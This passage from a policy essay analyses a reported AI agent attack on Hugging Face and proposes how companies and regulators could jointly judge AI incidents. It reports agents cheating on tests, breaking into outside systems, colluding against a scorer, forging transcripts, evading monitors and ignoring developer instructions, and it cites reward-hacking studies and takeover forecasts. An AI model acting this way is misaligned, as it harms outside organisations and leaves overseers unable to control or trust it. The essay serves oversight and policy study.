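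| They routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to complete hard tasks | Confirmed, on a much larger scale |
| METR knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios | Unchanged, since the agents sought access in order to pass a test |
| Monitoring a model's reasoning was likely to work | Not tested, because the monitors were off |

Someone who believed METR's findings would already have expected agents to cheat and overstep, but would have been surprised by how well the agents worked together and how much effort they put into the scorer. Cotra told Axios that even she was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scorer (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*).

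The attack also showed how important it is to turn the monitors on. Before the May report, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have detected the plan almost immediately. Reading a model's reasoning was therefore one of the best protections available.

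Bayes' rule can show how much the attack should have changed different people's estimates. Suppose that before the attack, a reader of METR's report thought there was an 80% chance that current agents would break into outside systems to pass a hard test, and a state official thought there was a 10% chance. Suppose also that the attack was ten times as likely if agents have this tendency, and that the two-year risk of catastrophe is 20 in 10,000 with it and 2 in 10,000 without it.

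| Person | Belief before | Belief after | Risk before, per 10,000 | Risk after, per 10,000 | Revealed risk, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader of METR's report | 80% | 98% | 16.4 | 19.6 | 3.2 |
| State official | 10% | 53% | 3.8 | 11.5 | 7.7 |

The reader still thinks the risk is higher than the official does, but the attack revealed less than half as much to the reader.

### Whether the attack was a one-off

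OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. If such unusual conditions could have led even well-behaved agents to attack, the attack is weak evidence that the agents generally tend to attack. If the likelihood ratio were 2 instead of 10, the official's belief would rise only from 10% to 18%, and the revealed risk would be 1.5 in 10,000 instead of 7.7.

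Cheating on tests is common. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models hacking tasks with clear rules, and each model tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Models have attacked outsiders elsewhere too. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests.

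The most direct evidence about messages from other agents comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026). In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid set programming problems that each included one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault. The set-up is a small, harmless version of the impossible tasks at OpenAI.

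In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

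Cheating spread even when it was caught. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 went on to cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three more rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% in networks without warnings.

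These results make OpenAI's combination of causes look less rare, because ordinary released models reproduced part of it when a task was broken and a cheat was visible. But writing code to pass a faulty test is far less serious than breaking into a company, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating also did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

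Models differ just as much in newer tests. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Most of the rates below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the rate for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the tracker.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
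|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. This suggests that training can greatly reduce cheating, so the behaviour seen in July does not have to continue in every later model. It also suggests that some other companies' models are much more likely to cheat.

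If 300 agents each have an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, there is a 91% chance that at least one will. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If agents can see each other's work, as Vaid's could, one agent's cheating may lead others to cheat. A developer therefore needs to test groups of agents as well as single ones.

A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks doesn't rule out worse behaviour, such as GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulations. The evidence since July suggests the event wasn't a one-off, but it doesn't establish how often cheating escalates into an attack on another company.

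### The case that it was minor

A sceptic can make a good case from OpenAI's own findings. OpenAI gave agents many tasks that none of its models had ever solved, allowed some of them far more reasoning than customers can buy, and switched off the usual safeguards. The agents' hacking was aimed only at passing the test, and it did not improve their scores. They accessed only five customer datasets. OpenAI also found that running the models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

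This argument is a strong reason to infer little from the attack about ordinary customers' use of these models. It is much weaker for the developer's own tests, where the most capable models run first. Developers routinely run capability tests without safeguards, and OpenAI admits that the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Some later agents will therefore also face impossible tasks with few safeguards. A narrow goal is also only partly reassuring, because it was enough to make agents attack another company.

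Some sceptics distrusted OpenAI's July announcement itself. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may be right about the tone, but the announcement did not exaggerate the attack. The outside investigation and OpenAI's fuller account in August described a larger attack and several missed warnings.

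### What the rival judgements disagree about

Cotra gave the most alarming judgement. She wrote that, compared with the cheating of six months before, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the earlier cases, single agents had edited a test or looked up an answer. Her figure describes how much further these agents had gone towards takeover in scale, cooperation, ambition and deception, not the probability of a takeover.

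Being more than halfway to takeover is consistent with very different chances of getting there. Suppose a path to takeover has ten steps and AI systems have completed six. The chance of completing the other four is 1 in 10,000 if each has a 10% chance, and 66% if each has a 90% chance. In late August, Cotra made one forecast that people can check. She expected agents to be able to set up a lasting, covert rogue deployment within about six months, but she did not predict a takeover in that time.

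Arnold and Llerena called the incident "quite attenuated" from future events that could cause mass injury or damage, because it had done so little harm. They wrote in July, before the public knew about the 1,200 agents, the forged transcripts or the intrusion into OpenAI's research cluster. These facts might have changed their view of the risk, though none of them involves physical harm.

OpenAI calls the attack an outlier in its technical report and a "warning shot" in a summary published the same day, which also says that today's models make loss of control possible. These statements are compatible because rare conditions can reveal an ability that will later matter under ordinary conditions.

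Some of the disagreement is about facts. Patel would have less reason to worry about a hidden deployment if outsiders examined the records from July 13 to 19, which the independent investigation did not cover. Experiments like Vaid's can measure how rare OpenAI's combination of causes is, and further tests can show whether newer models have the same motives. Cotra told Axios that securing test environments alone is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will find new holes. Her argument depends on the motives staying the same, but Gray Swan's results suggest they may be changing in some models.

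Other disagreements are about the path to catastrophe, and more facts about July would not settle them. Cotra thinks that agents willing to cooperate against a scorer could later cooperate against their developer. Platformer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people do. A sceptic can answer that cheating on a test needs only a few days of effort and a clear reward, while taking over a company would need secrecy and patience that these agents never showed. In the tree, the two sides disagree mostly about the third step and the 1% on the path through the company.

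The remaining disagreement is about which quantity matters. In the illustrative estimates, the attack changed the risk of catastrophe by between −0.7 and 0.5 in 10,000, had a 0.6 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, and revealed a further risk of 3.2 or 7.7 in 10,000. A sceptic who points to the limited damage is referring to the first two numbers, while Cotra is mainly referring to the third. Arnold and Llerena could accept all of Cotra's evidence and still think the attack came nowhere near a catastrophe.

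## How a company and a regulator could reach the same finding

A company and a regulator that disagree about an event may have to settle on one finding, because a pause or a penalty can depend on it. The company has the logs, the model and the staff who understand both, and it would lose the most from a finding that risk rose. The regulator takes the blame for a missed danger, but it usually has few specialists and no independent access to the logs or the model.

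In September 2026, a US senator still had to ask OpenAI by letter for a list of every case in which its agents had escaped (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). According to Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena wrote that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. The Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. Regulators can't verify those claims without access.

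A company and a regulator can reach opposite findings even from the same estimate. Suppose both think there is a 30% chance that an event's added risk is above the legal threshold. Wrongly calling the increase material would cost the company $40 million in delays, and wrongly calling it immaterial would cost it $10 million in later penalties. The company therefore minimises its expected loss by calling the increase material only if the chance is above 40/(40 + 10), or 80%. The regulator counts $5 million for a needless investigation and $45 million for a missed danger, so its cut-off is 10%. At 30% they disagree, although neither has misread the evidence. They therefore need to agree on a decision rule before an event happens, when neither knows which side the rule will favour.

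### Step 1: report the facts before judging the risk

A duty to report should depend on facts that an engineer on call can check:

- Someone copied model weights without permission.
- An AI system reached a network, account or machine outside the limits its developer set.
- An AI system disabled, evaded or falsified a log or a monitor.

None of these requires judging whether an event raised catastrophic risk. They would cover a case that SB 53's deception test seems to miss, in which Anthropic models broke into real systems while mistakenly treating the situation as an exercise.

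The company would send a notice of a few lines within, say, three days, and a judgement of the risk some weeks later. Arnold and Llerena propose something similar for cases where fast reporting would get in the way of stopping an incident. They suggest the law could require a simple notice first, then a thorough report once the incident is over or officials request one.

Companies should notify the regulator early so that it can ask for records before anyone deletes them. Early facts are often wrong, as OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack was in several respects, so companies should be able to correct a notice without penalty.

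OpenAI adopted a voluntary version on September 16, 2026, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published accounts of six incidents with it. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore its developer's messages into summaries of its own work. In another, a model searched public code for exposed keys, failed to get the data it was looking for, and made up earnings figures.

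*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's procedure for disclosing incidents. Any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, take it to senior leaders. OpenAI publishes a case within six business days if it is ready, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer, especially those involving other companies. The attack on Hugging Face was such a case, so the most serious events may have the loosest deadline. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an inquiry ends, and a regulator could make that notice compulsory.

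OpenAI had promised the framework after its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The company's leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The same article says the case fits neither of the categories with deadlines in the EU code, security breaches and serious harm. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026). A duty to report any system that goes outside its limits would have avoided the argument over categories.

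### Step 2: agree on the terms in advance

A company and a regulator can compare their estimates of added risk only if they use the same baseline, period and scenarios. There are reasonable arguments on both sides of each choice.

| Choice | What a company can argue | What a regulator can argue | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Use the best public model on the day, since the event didn't cause the risk from that model | Use a fixed date, or many small thefts will add up unnoticed | Judge the event by the first and track the total by the second |
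| Period | Keep it short, because forecasts beyond a year are guesswork | Keep it long, because stolen weights keep working | Two years, with a separate figure for the first six months |
| Scenarios | Use a closed list, so that nobody can invent a new disaster afterwards | Leave the list open, because most lists miss something | A closed list, plus a stated allowance for other paths |
| Threshold | Set it high, because a finding is costly | Set it low, because a catastrophe is costlier | A published number, expressed as an absolute increase |

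Small details can change the finding. In the earlier example of stolen weights, a different assumption about how fast the model's advantage shrinks lowered the added risk from 1.2 to 0.6 in 10,000, which would take it below a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

The regulator should consult companies and then publish one set of terms for all of them, so that no company can negotiate its own threshold. It will also have to revise those terms. Arnold and Llerena expect some kinds of event to become less worth reporting once people understand them, and would give an agency narrow powers to adjust the rules. California has reason to start soon because, according to Singer and colleagues, how it sorts incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

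### Step 3: decide who has to prove what

If the company's and the regulator's estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, they need a rule for settling the disagreement. They could presume that risk has materially increased whenever someone steals a complete copy of a model that its developer rates "High" for hacking. The company could rebut this presumption by showing that the thief can't run the copy, or that the best public model does about as well on an agreed test.

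A presumption puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds the evidence. The company can fairly object that it cannot prove who has the copy or what they intend, so the grounds for rebuttal should be facts it can find out.

Other presumptions could favour the company. If an outsider has confirmed that an escape left no keys, accounts or running copies behind, the company and the regulator could presume that the escape added no risk, though it may have revealed risk that already existed.

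The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already uses a process like this. Since 2024, it has sent plant owners every draft finding that an event was a precursor. Before that, it sent only those that put the risk at 1 in 10,000 or higher. The owner has 30 days to comment, and if it doesn't, the draft becomes final. An owner who argues that a standby pump would have cooled the reactor must send supporting documents. The NRC considers any comments and then publishes its final analysis, whether or not the owner agrees.

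### Step 4: estimate separately, then compare the inputs

Plant owners can also rerun the NRC's calculation, because they have access to the same computer model of their plant and the draft lists its assumptions. They can then dispute one assumption instead of the whole answer.

No such shared model exists for AI, and a regulator that saw the company's figure first might just adjust it instead of making its own estimate. Each side should write down its estimate and inputs before it sees the other's, as members of an expert panel do.

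Suppose someone steals the weights of an unreleased model, and the agreed threshold is an added risk of 1 in 10,000 over two years. Using the formula for stolen weights, the company estimates 0.2 in 10,000 and the regulator estimates 6 in 10,000.

| Input | Company | Regulator | Company's estimate if it adopts only this figure from the regulator, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous actor has a usable copy | 20% | 40% | 0.4 |
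| It attempts an attack before equal models are public | 1% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Average gain in the chance of success | 1 point | 5 points | 1.0 |

The gain in success accounts for more of the 30-fold gap between the estimates than either of the other inputs, and testers can measure at least part of it. They run 1,000 simulated attacks with the stolen model and 1,000 with the best public model, which costs about $170,000 at $85 a run. The stolen model succeeds 60 times and the public model 30 times, an advantage of three percentage points. Both sides expect public models to catch up steadily, so they use an average advantage of 1.5 points. The company's estimate rises to 0.3 in 10,000 and the regulator's falls to 1.8 in 10,000, which narrows the gap to sixfold.

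The company's and the regulator's estimates are still on opposite sides of the threshold, and no test can measure a thief's intentions. But the stolen model succeeded twice as often as the public one in the test, so the company can't rebut the presumption by arguing that the stolen model is no more capable. If the thief can also run the copy, the increase in risk counts as material. Both sides can sign that finding while recording different estimates.

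They should also vary the remaining inputs to see which could change the result. The NRC recommended this kind of extra analysis in 2008 for controversial or especially risky events.

### Step 5: use an investigator whose scope the company doesn't set

Both estimates depend on facts that the company supplied, so somebody else has to check those facts. In July 2026, METR proposed a way to do this. As The Decoder describes it, investigators would ask whether copies of a model colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and what in their training led to the behaviour. They would interview staff, read complete transcripts and try to reproduce the behaviour. In the most thorough inquiries, they would also remove parts of the training data to see what difference that made. This could take months, so METR suggests that a narrower inquiry could publish the basic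 facts sooner.

Access is not enough if the company chooses the investigators' questions. OpenAI's agreement with the METR and Redwood investigators excluded several of the most important questions about catastrophic risk.

Aviation handles this better. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, decides what an accident investigation covers. The airline and the manufacturer usually take part because the board needs their engineers, but they can't send lawyers or insurers. The board writes the conclusions. Annex 13 to the international civil aviation convention also lets countries that took part in an investigation dissent by commenting on the draft report. The investigating country must then either amend the report or, if the commenting countries wish, append their comments.

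Arnold and Llerena want a federal body for AI that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR, according to Common Dreams. Companies' own arrangements are weaker. Anthropic, for example, has commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine its models' behaviour, according to Parekh's *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026). An auditor that a company picks and pays may hesitate to ask awkward questions. A House bill from July would require security audits of the most powerful models by auditors that the Commerce Department accredits (Reuters, 2026). Accreditation would help to ensure competence but not independence. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor from a list of accredited ones and setting the questions, while the company pays.

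Companies have a serious argument against wide access, because every outsider who can run an unreleased model gives thieves another way to reach it. METR had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates*. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Investigators can reduce the risk of theft by working on the company's premises and taking no copies away.

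### Step 6: publish the reasoning

California's statement that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" doesn't show the next company how to judge its own event. A published finding should state its terms, the company's and the regulator's inputs, the point that decided the case and any dissent. After 20 findings, outsiders could check whether companies usually guessed lower than the test results and regulators guessed higher.

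### Objections

Broad reporting duties could send a small office more reports than it can handle. According to Parekh, Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Some came from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave, and others happened in the real world.

Reviewers can manage tens of thousands of AI episodes if they group them by cause before screening them. The NRC's reviewers screen out about 85% of the reports they read. At that rate, 30,000 AI episodes would leave 4,500 to analyse. If those 30,000 came from 300 causes, such as a hole in a particular sandbox, screening by cause would leave only 45 to analyse. A company could then send one notice per cause, stating the number of episodes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether repeats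 of the same failure are one incident or many, and that AI has no standard incident classes for sorting them.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of the episodes they set aside. If they set aside 25,000 and find nothing serious in a sample of 300, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of them, or about 250, could still be serious.

A company could reduce the number of incidents it has to report by looking for fewer of them, so a duty to report has to come with a duty to monitor. Outsiders can test the monitoring. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. An auditor could also plant harmless incidents and count how many the company reports. If it reports 12 of 20, its record of real incidents is probably missing many too.

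Employees are another check. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of incidents. SB 53 protects employees who report that their company has kept quiet about a critical safety incident, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law defines such incidents narrowly, so a wider definition would also protect more employees.

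Publishing how a model broke out could help attackers, and details of how it works could help rivals. SB 53 already keeps trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity or national security out of the state's published reports (text at Counsel Stack). An investigator can see this material and say what is missing from the public version.

This worked well in the investigation at OpenAI, where the investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it (beSpacific (2026)). It worked less well in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't check the reasoning.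 In such cases, at least the regulator should see the full version.

**Liability.** A company's lawyers will resist any written finding that its model increased the risk of mass death, particularly while California is suing OpenAI. American law addresses a similar fear in aviation by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. A law on AI incidents could protect the risk estimate in the same way. It shouldn't protect the underlying facts, because a company could then keep evidence out of court by putting it in a report. Separating the people who estimate risk from those who impose penalties would also help, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does by keeping its precursor programme independent of licensing.

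**Companies can game thresholds.** Any fixed threshold gives a company a reason to end up just below it. A threshold can also matter a lot when nobody cheats, as a case from 2026 shows. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of Anthropic's report said the company might plausibly have passed that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the company's models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

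If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, there is a 44% chance that the true figure is above 2, so "about 2, and possibly above it" is a more accurate description than "below 2". A finding should therefore give the number and its range, and the terms should specify what happens when the range includes the threshold. The terms should also require a joint estimate for events with a shared cause, so that a company can't report one large theft as five small ones.

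### A model finding

For the theft in Step 4, the finding could fit on one page. All of its details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Someone copied the weights of an unreleased model from a contractor's server |
| Dates | Theft on February 20, 2027; discovery on March 3; notice on March 5; finding on June 1 |
| Established facts | The thief took every file and the decryption key. The investigator confirmed this from network records that the contractor could not alter |
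| Unknown | Who has the copy, and whether they have passed it on |
| Known harm | None by May 25, which is weak evidence of safety |
| Agreed terms | Baseline: best public model. Period: two years. Scenarios: cyberattacks that cross SB 53's threshold for harm. Material increase: at least 1 in 10,000 |
| Test result | The stolen model succeeded in 60 of 1,000 simulated attacks and the best public model in 30 of 1,000 |
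| Company's estimate of added risk | 20% × 1% × 1.5 points = 0.3 in 10,000 |
| Regulator's estimate of added risk | 40% × 3% × 1.5 points = 1.8 in 10,000 |
| Main remaining disagreement | How likely the holder is to attempt an attack |
| Revealed risk | The contractor's security was weaker than either side believed. The regulator now puts the chance of another such theft within a year at 12%, up from 5%, which adds about 0.1 in 10,000 |
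| Escalation probability | Not estimated, because the thief still has the copy |
| Left out | Help to a rival developer; attacks with biological weapons |
| **Finding** | **The theft materially increased catastrophic risk. The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and the company has not rebutted the presumption** |
| Company's statement | The company accepts the finding under the agreed terms but believes the added risk is below the threshold |
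| Withheld from the public | The contractor's name and the details of the simulated attacks. The investigator and the regulator have seen both |
| Action | The company gives software makers early access to its own copy so that they can find and patch flaws |
| Next review | When a public model matches the stolen one, when new evidence appears, or on December 1, 2027, whichever comes first |
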